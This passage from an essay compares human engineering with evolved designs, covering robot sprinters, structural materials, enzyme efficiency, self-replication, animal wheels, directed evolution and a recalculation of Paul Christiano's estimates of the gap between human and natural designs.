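So Burden and colleagues' claim that animals are faster at every size no longer holds for people on a prepared course. It probably still holds for other animals. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) quotes a rule for an animal's top speed v, in kilometres per hour, from its mass m in kilograms:

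v = 25.5 m^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 m^−0.6))

The first factor makes larger animals faster, but the second holds back very heavy ones, which run out of quickly available energy before they can reach full speed. For an animal of 50 to 70 kilograms, the rule gives 62 to 63 kilometres per hour. Lightning's reported top speed is 14.5 metres per second, or 52 kilometres per hour. That is faster than Bolt but slower than a typical animal of about a person's weight, and much slower than a cheetah, which can exceed 100 kilometres per hour.

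The robots are also far less robust. Handlers could pick up fallen robots during the half-marathon, and Lightning needed help after a collision near the finish, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). SlashGear's *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's objection that the course was "all pre-mapped". At the August Games, some robots never started or collapsed just after the gun, and staff carried away almost all the robots in the 100-metre final on stretchers. More encouragingly, *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026) reports that a robot played tennis against a person and anticipated unpredictable moves.

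These results partly support the idea that integration was the problem. Tiangong Ultra became two and a half times as fast in a year, a bigger improvement than motors and batteries made in that time. Engineers also made the four-legged robot Hound 44 percent faster by including a model of its motors when they trained its controller, according to *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots*. But the sprinters' bodies changed too. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games, so we can't credit the whole improvement to better coordination.

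Robots may also run somewhat like animals without being designed to. In *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, Crowley, Dao and colleagues (2025) searched for the most efficient way for the robot Cassie to run at each speed. Key features of the resulting gaits closely resembled human running, even though Cassie's body is quite different from a person's. This suggests that physics favours certain ways of running on two legs, whatever the legs are made of.

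### Silk, bone and wood against steel and carbon fibre

Stiffness, strength and toughness are separate properties of a material. Stiffness is its resistance to stretching or bending, strength is the stress it can take before it fails, and toughness is the energy it absorbs before it breaks. A brittle material can therefore be strong without being tough.

The table divides each property by density or mass. The stiffness and strength figures for bone, steel and carbon-fibre composite come from Burden, and the silk figures are calculated from Vogel's. The wood figures and the other energy-to-break figures are rough typical values.

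| Material | Stiffness / density (MPa·m³/kg) | Strength / density (kPa·m³/kg) | Energy to break (J/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider silk | 8 | 1,500 | 160,000 |
| Bone | 10 | 85 | 2,000 |
| Wood, along the grain | 22 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Steel | 25 | 172 | 800–30,000 |
| Carbon-fibre composite | 71 | 516 | 2,000 |

For its weight, carbon-fibre composite is about seven times as stiff as bone and six times as strong. Bare carbon fibres are also stronger than silk for their weight, though the composite appears weaker than silk because it includes the plastic that holds its fibres together. Silk is tougher, because carbon fibre hardly stretches before it snaps. Steel's toughness varies so much because the hardest steels break after stretching very little, while soft stainless steel can stretch by half its length.

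Burden and colleagues write that steel has the lowest strength for its weight of the materials they compare, but in their own supplement its strength for its weight is about twice that of bone.

Wood looks ordinary in the table but makes excellent columns. A slender column fails by buckling, and a thicker one resists buckling better. The load F that a solid column of length L can carry before it buckles follows

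F ∝ E × A² / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material and A is the area of the column's cross-section. Its mass is density × A × L. For a given load and length, the lightest column therefore comes from the material with the highest value of

√E / density

Wood has a stiffness of 11 gigapascals and a density of half a tonne per cubic metre, so it scores nearly four times as high as steel and about as high as carbon-fibre composite. A wooden column can support the same load as a steel one at little more than a quarter of the weight, though it will be thicker. This may be why a tree, which is mostly a column, can do so well without metal. Wood is much weaker across the grain, so the direction of the grain matters in both carpentry and living trees.

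Organisms make silk and bone under far milder conditions than people use to make steel and carbon fibre. A spider spins silk at the temperature of its surroundings, from protein dissolved in water. Bone forms at body temperature from protein and dissolved minerals. Steelmakers melt iron at more than 1,500 °C, and makers of carbon fibre heat plastic threads to at least 1,000 °C without oxygen.

However, making a material under mild conditions can still take a lot of energy. A kilogram of dry wood contains about 19 megajoules of energy. If a tree stores 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, it needs 1,900 megajoules of sunlight to grow that kilogram. Making a kilogram of steel from ore takes roughly 20 megajoules, mostly from coal. Wood is cheaper only because sunlight is free and people can wait several decades for the tree to grow.

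### How good are enzymes?

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Textbooks often use the fastest ones as evidence of evolution's skill. An enzyme's speed depends on how much of its target molecule, the substrate, is available:

rate = kcat × [E] × [S] / (KM + [S])

Here [E] and [S] are the concentrations of enzyme and substrate. The turnover number, kcat, is how many substrate molecules one enzyme molecule can convert per second when substrate is plentiful. KM is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half that speed. When substrate is scarce, the reaction rate is close to (kcat / KM) × [E] × [S], so kcat/KM measures how efficiently the enzyme converts substrate at low concentrations.

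An enzyme can't convert molecules faster than they reach it by drifting through water. This diffusion limit is about 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ per molar per second, according to *Second order rate constants of diffusion limited enzymes* in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. A few enzymes come close. CSB/SJU's *Enzymes with kcat/Km values close to diffusion controlled* lists a kcat/KM of 2.4 × 10⁸ for triose phosphate isomerase, which helps cells break down sugar.

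Most enzymes are much slower. In *The moderately efficient enzyme* (2011), Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues analysed published values for several thousand enzymes and found a median kcat/KM of about 10⁵, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times below the diffusion limit. BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes* gives a range of 10³ to 10⁶ for about 60 percent of them. The median turnover number was about 10 per second, against a theoretical maximum of 10⁶ to 10⁷.

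An engineer who aims to match a typical enzyme therefore has a much easier target than textbooks suggest. But the speed of a typical enzyme doesn't show that evolution was unable to produce a faster one. Most enzymes work in a chain of reactions, and speeding up one step does little if another step is slower or the cell already has enough of the product. Some reactions are also much harder to speed up than others.

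Designers have recently matched the efficiency of a typical natural enzyme. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington described computer-designed enzymes that split ester bonds with a catalytic efficiency (kcat/KM) of up to 2.2 × 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹. The same year, Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a reaction that chemists use as a standard test. Their best initial design had an efficiency of 12,700 M⁻¹ s⁻¹. A further designed change raised this to more than 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹, with a turnover number of 30 per second. Earlier designs had usually needed many rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory to reach this efficiency.

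Matching the median is less impressive when the reaction is easy. Without a catalyst, a molecule in the Kemp test reacts about once in ten days, so the Weizmann enzyme speeds it up around 30 million times. The fastest natural enzymes speed up their reactions more than 10¹⁶ times, because those reactions would otherwise take millions of years. Designers also still depend on living things to make their enzymes. They order a gene for the new enzyme and put it into bacteria, which produce it.

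### Growth, repair and self-copying

Von Neumann worked out what a self-copying machine would need in the same 1948 lecture in which he compared neurons with vacuum tubes. One unit builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Another copies the instructions, and a controller runs both and puts the copy into the new machine. The instructions have to describe all three units, but they don't have to describe themselves, because the copier can duplicate them without interpreting them. If they did, they would need to contain an endless series of descriptions of themselves. Biologists later found much the same arrangement in cells, which both follow the instructions in their DNA and copy them.

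Ribosomes do most of the building in a cell by joining amino acids, of which there are 20 main kinds, into chains in the order that a gene specifies. Most chains then fold into working shapes by themselves or with a little help, and drift until they meet the parts they fit. The cell therefore needs no separate machine to shape and install each part. A ribosome in the bacterium *E. coli* adds up to about 20 amino acids a second. Its own proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids, so it could make a full set of them in roughly six minutes. The whole bacterium can divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth.

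A human factory has nothing as versatile as a ribosome. Casting steel, winding motors and etching computer chips are separate processes, and each needs its own machines, which come from other factories. The RepRap project, which began in 2005, designed 3D printers to make as many of their own parts as possible. They could print many of their plastic parts, but people had to supply the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printers. To copy itself fully, a printer would also have to make its own chips, which requires a factory that costs billions of dollars and depends on thousands of suppliers.

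Organisms can grow and repair themselves more easily than machines can because the cells that build them remain inside them. The review of Vogel's book in American Scientist quotes his remark that it is strange for cells to make things larger than themselves. Each cell adds material where it is, so a tree can keep functioning while it grows for centuries, and a broken bone already has cells at the site of the damage. A finished aeroplane no longer has the machinery that built it. Engineers have made plastics containing tiny capsules of liquid resin, which burst when a crack reaches them and glue it shut, but a burst capsule can't mend a second crack in the same place.

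Robots have begun to grow in a limited way. In 2025 researchers at Columbia University demonstrated robots, made of magnetic rods, that could pick up more rods and add them to their bodies. One four-sided robot used an extra rod as a walking stick and moved downhill about two thirds faster. The rods already contained motors and batteries, though, so the robots were attaching finished parts rather than making new ones from raw material, as animals do when they turn food into tissue.

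The closest people have come to making a self-copying system is a modified bacterium. In 2016 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a cell with only 473 genes, whose DNA they had made chemically. They had to put this DNA into an existing cell, which supplied the ribosomes and membrane it needed to start working, and they didn't know what 149 of the genes did. People can now rewrite a cell's DNA, but they can't yet build a whole cell from non-living parts.

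Low demand is part of the reason. A manufacturer that can hire workers and buy parts gains little from a machine that can make all its own parts, and such a machine would probably be slower than specialised equipment. A bacterium has no suppliers, so it must make its own parts to reproduce.

### Performance in use and cost of manufacture

Some human inventions have no known counterpart in living things. No known organism communicates by radio, which carries signals about three million times as fast as the fastest nerves and has let engineers communicate with Voyager 1 from more than 20 billion kilometres away. No organism is known to have built or used a nuclear reactor either, although natural reactors existed in uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, two million times the energy in a kilogram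 of fat.

The table includes these inventions alongside the main cases so far. It shows performance in use and manufacturing cost separately, because people usually do much better on performance than on cost.

| Case | Performance in use | Cost of manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Boeing 747 and albatross about level on energy in still air; aeroplanes faster and stronger, insects far ahead of tiny robots | A bird grows from an egg; a 747 needs a factory and many suppliers |
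| Computing | Chips a million times faster; energy efficiency uncertain by a factor of thousands | A brain grows on food; a chip factory costs billions of dollars |
| Sunlight to fuel | Panels with water splitting: 12–14%; crops: about 1% | Panel repays its energy in about a year; duckweed doubles in about two days |
| Running | Robots beat people on a prepared track; animals far ahead on rough ground and in robustness | Animals grow and heal; people must build and repair robots |
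| Structural materials | Carbon-fibre composite six times as strong as bone for its weight; silk tougher than either | Bone forms at body temperature; carbon fibre needs at least 1,000 °C |
| Enzymes | Best designs match the natural median; best natural enzymes about 1,000 times better | Bacteria make both |
| Self-copying | Bacterium: as little as 20 minutes; no complete machine exists | The copying is the manufacture |
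| Radio links | No known living counterpart | Needs refined metals and electronics |
| Nuclear reactors | Fuel holds two million times as much energy as fat; no known living counterpart | Needs refined fuel and usually years of construction |

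## Why does evolution win some contests and lose others?

Natural selection has run far more trials than engineers ever will, and those trials test whole organisms in the conditions they live in. But an organism has to grow, feed itself and reproduce using materials that cells can handle, and so did each of its ancestors. Engineers do best where those requirements most limit what an organism can do.

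### Why hasn't it evolved already?

Anyone who hopes to improve on an organism has to explain why the improvement hasn't already evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature*, which is about ways to enhance people, such as drugs that improve memory. They describe three kinds of answer.

One reason evolution loses some contests is that the tradeoffs have changed. The human brain is 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. A brain that used even more energy could have done more harm than good to ancestors who were often short of food, but could benefit people who have plenty to eat.

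Another reason is that people's goals differ from what evolution selects for. Contraceptives give people more control over their lives, but natural selection doesn't favour a body that switches off its own fertility. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone who alters the body for such goals to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a rain collector.

The remaining reason is evolutionary restriction. Limits on what natural selection can reach may keep even a very useful trait from ever appearing.

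Bostrom and Sandberg use the challenge mainly as a warning that if nobody can explain why an attractive change hasn't evolved, it may well have a hidden drawback. The warning matters less for machines built from scratch, because there is no working body to damage. But the three answers still apply to these machines, often more strongly. A computer can draw its power from the grid, and its makers can choose any goal they like.

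Their main reassurance is that fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads takes much less skill than building the car, so people may be able to improve a body they could never have designed. This does not apply to someone who builds a machine from nothing, because they have no working design to improve. The answers explain why a better design might exist, but engineers still have to find it.

### What natural selection can't reach

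Evolution can't produce some materials because DNA codes only for proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes more than 6.1 electronvolts, about 20 times what a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that organisms are very unlikely to grow diamond teeth, titanium skeletons or silicon chips. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals but can't join them into solid metal.

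A shortage of metal is a less convincing explanation. The review of Vogel's book in American Scientist points out that iron dissolved easily in the sea three billion years ago, when there was little free oxygen. Organisms do use iron compounds. Chitons, a group of molluscs, cap their teeth with magnetite, an iron oxide.

Organisms that can't make one material may still get the same result with another. Spiders can't make steel, but their silk is stronger for its weight. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore add that before attributing evolution's failure to a restriction, we should check that organisms couldn't have achieved the same effect by another route.

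Populations can also get stuck because a change that would help once complete won't normally spread if the halfway stage does harm. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the appendix as an example. People might have survived better without one, but a smaller appendix seems more likely to become inflamed, so selection can't gradually eliminate it. Surgeons avoid this problem by removing the whole appendix at once.

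The gene behind sickle-cell disease shows how inheritance itself can keep a population from its best state. One copy of the sickle version protects against malaria, while two copies cause a severe blood disease. Suppose, for illustration, that people with one copy have a reproductive success of 1.00, people with none 0.85 and people with two 0.20. In the simple model of selection given earlier, the population stops changing when the sickle version's share of all copies is

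p = (1.00 − 0.85) / (2 × 1.00 − 0.85 − 0.20) ≈ 0.16

At that point about 27 percent of babies have the protection, 71 percent don't, and 2.5 percent have the disease. Everyone would be best off with exactly one copy, but each child of two such parents has a one in four chance of having the disease and a one in four chance of having no protection. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people could avoid this problem with genetic screening or with a drug that does the gene's job.

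Competition can also keep a species stuck with wasteful traits. A peacock with a small, plain tail would fail to attract mates, even if the species would be better off without elaborate tails. Similarly, a forest of short trees would catch about as much sunlight as a forest of tall ones, but any tree that saved wood by staying short would end up in the shade. The owner of a solar farm can avoid this problem by putting all the panels at the same height.

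Finally, a useful trait may not have had time to spread. If each copy of a new gene version adds 0.1 percent to reproductive success, the time it takes to rise from 0.01 percent of all copies to half of them is about

t = ln(9,999) / 0.001 ≈ 9,200 generations

A mutation with a 0.1 percent advantage takes about 9,200 generations to spread, which is 230,000 years for people at 25 years per generation. With a 10 percent advantage, it takes only 92 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive mutation, which helps only those who have two copies, but the arithmetic fits a mutation that also helps in single copies. With random mating, a rare recessive mutation with a 0.1 percent advantage would need about 10 million generations, because hardly anyone would inherit two copies.

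### Lungs, nerves and retinas

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something useful from whatever is lying around. He thought it misleading to compare it to an engineer, who has a plan, and materials and tools made for the task. His example was the lung. Certain fish in stagnant pools got extra oxygen by swallowing air and absorbing it through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a larger absorbing surface did better, pouches formed, and over many generations the pouches became lungs.

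New proteins, too, mostly come from old ones. A gene is accidentally copied, one copy keeps doing the original job, and the spare can change until it does something else. Jacob thought there was practically no chance of a working protein arising from a random string of amino acids.

According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, people have used Jacob's image of evolution as a tinkerer to argue against intelligent design, and synthetic biologists have used it to promote their plans for re-engineering life. Both arguments are strongest if tinkering produces poor results. But lungs work well, whatever they started as, so an improvised history doesn't show that a design performs badly.

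The recurrent laryngeal nerve is the usual example of a bad layout. It carries signals between the brain and the larynx, or voice box, but it runs down into the chest, loops under a large artery and climbs back up the neck. *Neurological Complications in Thyroid Surgery* explains that the heart and its great vessels move downwards as an embryo grows, dragging the nerve with them. McGill University puts the human detour at 10 centimetres and the nerve's length in large giraffes at nearly 5 metres. Wedel (2012), in *A monument of inefficiency*, inferred that the long-necked dinosaurs had the same arrangement, because all living four-limbed vertebrates share it. In *Supersaurus*, whose neck was perhaps 14 metres long, the nerve would have measured at least 28 metres.

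The laryngeal nerve can take a direct route, at least on the right side of the body. *Identification of non-recurrent right inferior laryngeal nerve during thyroidectomy* estimates that about 0.5 percent of thyroid surgery patients have a nerve that does. But the direct route almost always comes with an abnormal artery. *The Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve* explains that in these people, the vessel that normally pulls the nerve down partly disappeared in the embryo, and the replacement artery runs behind the oesophagus, where it can make swallowing difficult. Selection therefore can't easily shorten the nerve without rearranging the blood supply.

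Rerouting the nerve would gain people little, because at 50 metres per second a 10-centimetre detour delays a signal by two thousandths of a second. In *Supersaurus* a signal would have taken more than half a second to travel the whole nerve, and if Wedel is right, the nerve still kept its route.

The vertebrate retina is a more doubtful case. Jacob noted that our eyes and an octopus's work in almost the same way, but that our light-sensitive cells point away from the light while the octopus's point towards it. In our eyes, light has to cross several layers of nerve tissue before it reaches those cells. The nerve fibres lie on the inner side of the retina and have to leave through a hole, which gives each eye a blind spot that octopus eyes don't have.

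The vertebrate retina is inverted, with its nerve layers in front of its light-sensitive cells, but this layout may have benefits. It puts the light-sensitive cells next to a layer of pigmented cells and a rich blood supply. The light-sensitive cells replace about a tenth of their light-sensitive membranes every day, and the pigmented layer disposes of the waste. In very small eyes, the layout also saves room, because the nerve tissue fills space that the eye needs anyway for focusing. In 2007 a team in Germany reported that long support cells in the retina guide light through the nerve layers, much as optical fibres do.

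It is hard to tell how strongly these benefits count in favor of the retina's layout. The light-guiding cells may only reduce a problem that the layout caused, and nobody has compared our retina with an otherwise identical one facing the other way. Engineers can't assume the layout is a mistake, but they have no reason to copy it in a camera, because a camera's sensor doesn't need daily renewal.

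### Why animals don't have wheels

One of two competing explanations for why animals don't have wheels is that they can't easily evolve an axle. A wheel has to turn without limit, so no blood vessel or nerve can run into it without twisting. Wolchover, in *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*, quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who thought the problem of tangled vessels and nerves "too vivid to need spelling out". Muscles attach to both of the parts they move, so they couldn't turn a wheel directly. A partly evolved wheel would also be useless to the animals that had it.

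These obstacles may not be absolute. A wheel could be made of dead material, like a fingernail, so it would need no blood supply. Muscles could turn it through a crank, as a cyclist's legs do.

Michael LaBarbera of the University of Chicago gave the other explanation in 1983, arguing that wheels would rarely be much use to an animal. Wheels roll well on hard, flat surfaces, but their rolling resistance is five to eight times as high on fairly firm soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as high on sand. A wheel also can't easily climb anything taller than about 40 percent of its own height, and natural ground has obstacles of every size, most of them small. A wheeled animal the size of a mouse would keep running into obstacles too tall for it to climb. After the Roman Empire's roads decayed, people in the Middle East and North Africa largely gave up carts for camels.

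Rotation isn't clearly better than flapping in water or air either. Science Musings (1993) reports LaBarbera's figures for the share of supplied power that becomes thrust: about 60 percent for a ship's propeller, 80 percent for an aircraft's, and up to 96 percent for a flexible flapping surface. Propellers suit engineers partly because their engines already turn a shaft.

Bacteria do have rotary motors. About half of known species swim with at least one flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped filament that a ring of proteins spins at its base. Protons flowing into the cell drive the motor, and the fastest swimmers cover 60 of their own lengths in a second. Why rotation suits them depends on the Reynolds number, which Purcell (1977), a lecture on the physics of swimming microbes, defines as

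R = av / ν

where a is the swimmer's size, v its speed and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For a fish 10 centimetres long moving at 1 metre per second in water, R is about 100,000, and the fish can coast. For a bacterium one micrometre long moving at 30 micrometres per second, it is about 0.00003. Inertia then hardly matters, and a stiff paddle that swings back along the same path undoes whatever progress it made. A turning corkscrew never has to retrace its path.

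The axle is also easier to evolve at that size. The filament is a string of proteins that needs no blood supply, and the motor's parts seem to have had other uses first, perhaps in a device for injecting toxins into other cells. LaBarbera concluded that organisms have evolved rotation wherever it is a feasible way to travel. This slightly overstates the case, since some deserts and salt flats are hard and smooth, yet no animals there have wheels. But he is probably right that a better axle alone wouldn't have produced wheeled animals. People built roads as well as wheels, so a fair comparison between wheels and legs should include the cost of the roads.

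### Advantages on each side

Microbes test far more variants than laboratories do. In 1998, William Whitman and colleagues estimated that bacteria and similar organisms produce about 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells a year. If one in a thousand has a new mutation, that makes more than 10²⁷ trials a year. The largest laboratory collections of proteins contain roughly 10¹³ variants. Neither microbes nor laboratories come close to trying every possible protein, because a chain of 100 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences.

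Large animals get far fewer trials because their populations are small and they breed slowly. This may partly explain why the best enzymes come close to a physical limit while most birds' wings are far from the best shape.

Each of evolution's trials is also realistic, because a wild animal faces cold, hunger, parasites and accidents together, including combinations that no engineer would think to test. But the result contains little information about what went wrong. Bostrom and Sandberg note that selection can add only a few bits of information to a genome per generation, far less than the Wright brothers could learn from a day in their wind tunnel.

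Evolution's other great advantage is that organisms build themselves molecule by molecule. Vogel, quoted in American Scientist, observes that small changes in the amount and arrangement of a composite's ingredients greatly change its properties. Cells control that arrangement throughout a bone or a tree trunk. Chip makers work at a similarly fine scale, but mostly on flat wafers in very clean factories.

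Engineers have foresight. They can start from a goal and think backwards, as Bostrom and Sandberg put it, so a design can pass through stages that don't work. Engineers can also borrow from any field, as the Wright brothers did from birds and bicycles. A fox has no comparable way to acquire a snake's venom. Bacteria do swap genes, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads, but animals rarely do.

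Engineers can also use concentrated fuels and extreme conditions. The gas entering a jet engine's turbine can be hotter than 1,400 °C, which would destroy any protein. Machines also don't have to keep themselves alive. A bird has to use the same body to fly, find food, fight disease and raise young. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an experiment in which activating birds' immune systems raised their resting energy use by 29 percent. An airliner doesn't have to fly while it is being built, and mechanics can remove its engines in a hangar.

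### Directed evolution and protein models

Some of the best new proteins come from combining engineering with evolution. In directed evolution, researchers make random changes to a gene, put the variants into bacteria, test the protein each produces, and repeat with the best. They need a good test, but they don't need to know why a change helps.

In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold, at the California Institute of Technology, used this method on subtilisin, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins. After several rounds, they had a version that was 256 times as active as the original in a solvent that normally cripples the enzyme. In 2016 Arnold's group took a protein from a hot-spring bacterium and evolved it to join carbon to silicon, which no known organism does. With three changes, the protein was at least 15 times as productive as the best synthetic catalysts.

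Both results fit Bostrom and Sandberg's answer that natural selection favors different traits from the ones people want. No bacterium had needed an enzyme for either task, so improvements were easy to find. Natural selection had supplied a protein that already folded and worked. The researchers chose the goal and the test, but they did not design the successful mutations.

ESM3, a neural network that the company EvolutionaryScale described in *Science* in 2025, is a harder case. It was trained on data from about 2.8 billion proteins, most of them natural, to fill in missing parts of their sequences, structures and functions. It can also propose new proteins. The team used it to design a fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. One of the first designs glowed, but about 50 times more faintly than natural ones. A second round, starting from that design, produced a protein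 about as bright as natural ones, though slower to reach full brightness. It shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

The team equated that difference to 500 million years of evolution, a measure of distance based on how long natural fluorescent proteins took to diverge that far. This doesn't mean the model did 500 million years of work, because natural selection wasn't directed toward this protein, and the model learned from the surviving results of billions of years of selection.

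People built ESM3, chose the goal and tested the proteins, but they also gave the model part of the natural design to start from, including the amino acids that form the glowing centre. I would count the resulting protein as a human success if the question is what people can now make. It is much weaker evidence of what they could have made if glowing jellyfish had never evolved. A comparison that treats the protein as an independent human solution credits some of evolution's work to humans as well as to evolution.

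### A rule for new problems

To predict which side will lead on a new problem, start with what the performance measure rewards.

1. Does it reward something that cells can't make or survive, such as solid metal, great heat or a concentrated fuel?
2. Does it leave out work that people can do for the machine, such as refuelling it, repairing it or preparing the ground?
3. Does it depend on fine structure throughout an object, or on doing many jobs at once in a small body under unpredictable conditions?

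A yes to either of the first two questions favours engineers, and a yes to the third favours evolution. If no answer is a clear yes, or the answers conflict, the two sides should be close or the winner should depend on details of the measure.

None of the questions matters much when comparing the energy that large flyers need to carry a kilogram through still air. Fuel that holds more energy doesn't help, because the measure counts the energy used, and wings obey the same physics whatever they are made of. The rule therefore predicts a close result, and the 747 and the albatross are about equally efficient. At the size of an insect, the power supply, muscles, sensors and controls all have to fit into about a gram, so the third question favours evolution, and the best robots of that size are indeed far behind insects.

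The rule is less accurate for enzymes. It predicts that evolution should lead, because an enzyme's speed depends on the exact position of its atoms. The best natural enzymes are in fact about 1,000 times as efficient as the best computer-designed ones, but designers have already matched the typical natural enzyme, which the rule gave no reason to expect. The rule leaves out how much the organism had to gain from a better enzyme, which for many enzymes is very little, so a forecaster should consider that too.

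Neither case is a severe test of the rule, since both results were known before it was written. A fairer test would be to use the rule to write down a prediction about a problem that engineers have only begun to work on.

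## Is the gap between human and natural designs regular enough to forecast with?

The survey in which Paul Christiano compared a brain with a V100 chip also covered organs, leaves, eyes and limbs. He concluded that human designs typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as natural ones for the same performance, and that their manufacturing costs are worse by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He was surprised that the gap was so small and so consistent. If the gap is consistent, a forecaster could measure what an animal uses for a task and multiply by the usual gap to estimate what a machine will need before anyone has built one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a similar method in a 2020 forecast of AI. The gap varies too much for a precise estimate, but her forecast seems to have gone wrong mainly for another reason.

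### Christiano's table

Christiano gave each gap in orders of magnitude. Some entries in his table differ from the calculations behind them, so both are shown here. Nature is ahead except where noted.

| Human design | Measure | Gap in his table | Gap in his working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 3 | 2–3 |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | Panel ahead by 1 | Panel slightly ahead |
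| Solar panel | Payback time | 4 | 4 |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback time | 2 | 3 |
| V100 chip | Operations per watt | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| V100 chip | Manufacturing energy | 4 | 5 |
| Camera sensor | Performance for the power used | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Locomotion | Energy used | 2 | None |

The row on energy storage compares a liver, which turns sugar into fat, with industrial plants that turn electricity into liquefied natural gas. Christiano estimated that the plants would need about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build them, and that a liver would need about 12. The liver is faster by a factor of about 1,700, but that figure depends on his guess that a fifth of the liver's machinery makes fat.

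For the camera, he used a 2003 sensor that drew ten times as much power as a human eye and had a tenth of the eye's resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these differences gives a 10,000-fold gap. He thought this was somewhat unfair to the camera, because the eye doesn't reach its best on every measure at once. For example, its vision is sharp only in the centre of the visual field.

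Even taken at face value, the table is less regular than Christiano's summary suggests. The gaps in the six rows about performance in use average 1.75 orders of magnitude, below his typical range of two to three. They range from a solar panel ten times better than a leaf to a camera about 3,000 times worse than an eye. Christiano knew the sample was small, and he wanted to know how often the gap exceeds three orders of magnitude.

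The artificial organs may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Christiano noted that an organ 100 times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless to a patient, so few people try to build one. No machine does everything a liver does, so the liver's main functions are missing from the table.

### Turning prices into energy

To compare manufacturing costs, Christiano converted the price of each human product into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. For an organ, he counted the energy in its fat and protein, and estimated that making these from simpler ingredients adds 15 to 30 percent.

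For computing, he guessed that a V100 costs $3,000 to make. He needed 20 of them to match his figure for the brain:

20 × $3,000 / $0.05 per kWh = 1,200,000 kWh

A brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and contains about 2 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the chips cost around 600,000 times as much. He thought this was probably ten times too high, so he estimated five orders of magnitude.

Energy is only a small part of what most products cost. The rest covers labour, equipment, research and profit, but Christiano counted only energy on the biological side. He accepted that this could make evolution look better by up to a factor of ten, but still thought it the fairest method. One argument for it is that a factory needs workers and machines, so counting only its electricity would leave out much of what it uses.

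Solar panels provide a check on Christiano's method of estimating energy from price, because researchers have measured the energy used to make them. He converted a price of $1 per watt into 20 kilowatt-hours per watt, which a panel would need 20,000 hours of full sunshine to generate. At five hours a day, that would take 4,000 days. Measurements show that a European rooftop system generates the energy used to make it in about one year, so his method overstates the energy by a factor of about 11, slightly more than he allowed for. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. Counting only the measured energy, panels are about 700 times slower than these plants, compared with 8,000 times slower by his method.

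### Kidneys and hearts

A home dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week. Christiano averaged this to 170 watts. He didn't know how much energy kidneys use, so he guessed from their share of body mass. Kidneys make up about 0.5 percent of the body, which uses 80 watts, and he rounded the result to 0.5 watts:

170 W / 0.5 W = 340, or 2.5 orders of magnitude

But kidneys use far more energy than their weight suggests, mostly to pump salt back into the blood. According to figures that the physiologist Marinos Elia compiled in 1992, a kilogram of kidney uses about 440 kilocalories a day, nearly twice as much as a kilogram of brain. Two kidneys weigh about 0.3 kilograms, so they use 130 kilocalories a day, or 6.4 watts:

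170 W / 6.4 W ≈ 27, or 1.4 orders of magnitude

The machine also does less work than the kidneys. It might clear small waste molecules from 250 millilitres of blood a minute, or 150 litres over ten hours, while healthy kidneys filter around 1,000 litres of fluid from the blood in a week. For each litre cleared, the machine uses about 180 times as much energy as the kidneys, a gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude. By either measure the gap is smaller than the 3 orders of magnitude in Christiano's table, but switching measures changes it almost as much as correcting the kidneys' power does.

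The comparison for the heart has the same problem. Christiano gave the natural heart's power as 2.5 watts, but Elia's figures imply about 7. Christiano believed an artificial heart draws much less than 50 watts, and even 50 would be only about seven times the power implied by Elia's figures. Modern implanted pumps that help the left side of the heart run on roughly 5 watts, so for this part of the job they may use about as much power as the natural heart.

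With the dialysis machine at 1.4 orders of magnitude and the artificial heart at 0.5, the average gap in use falls from 1.75 to 1.3, which is a factor of about 20. The spread doesn't shrink, because the solar panel and the camera are still the two extremes.

### Leaves and panels

Christiano also compared the weight of panels and leaves. He took a panel of 60 cells, weighing 40 pounds, to have an area of about 10 square metres. Each cell is 156 millimetres square, so the real area is

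60 × 0.156 m × 0.156 m ≈ 1.5 m²

The panel therefore weighs about 12 kilograms per square metre, not 1.8. Rice leaves weigh 20 to 50 grams per square metre, which makes them 250 to 600 times lighter than the panel, compared with Christiano's estimate of 50 times.

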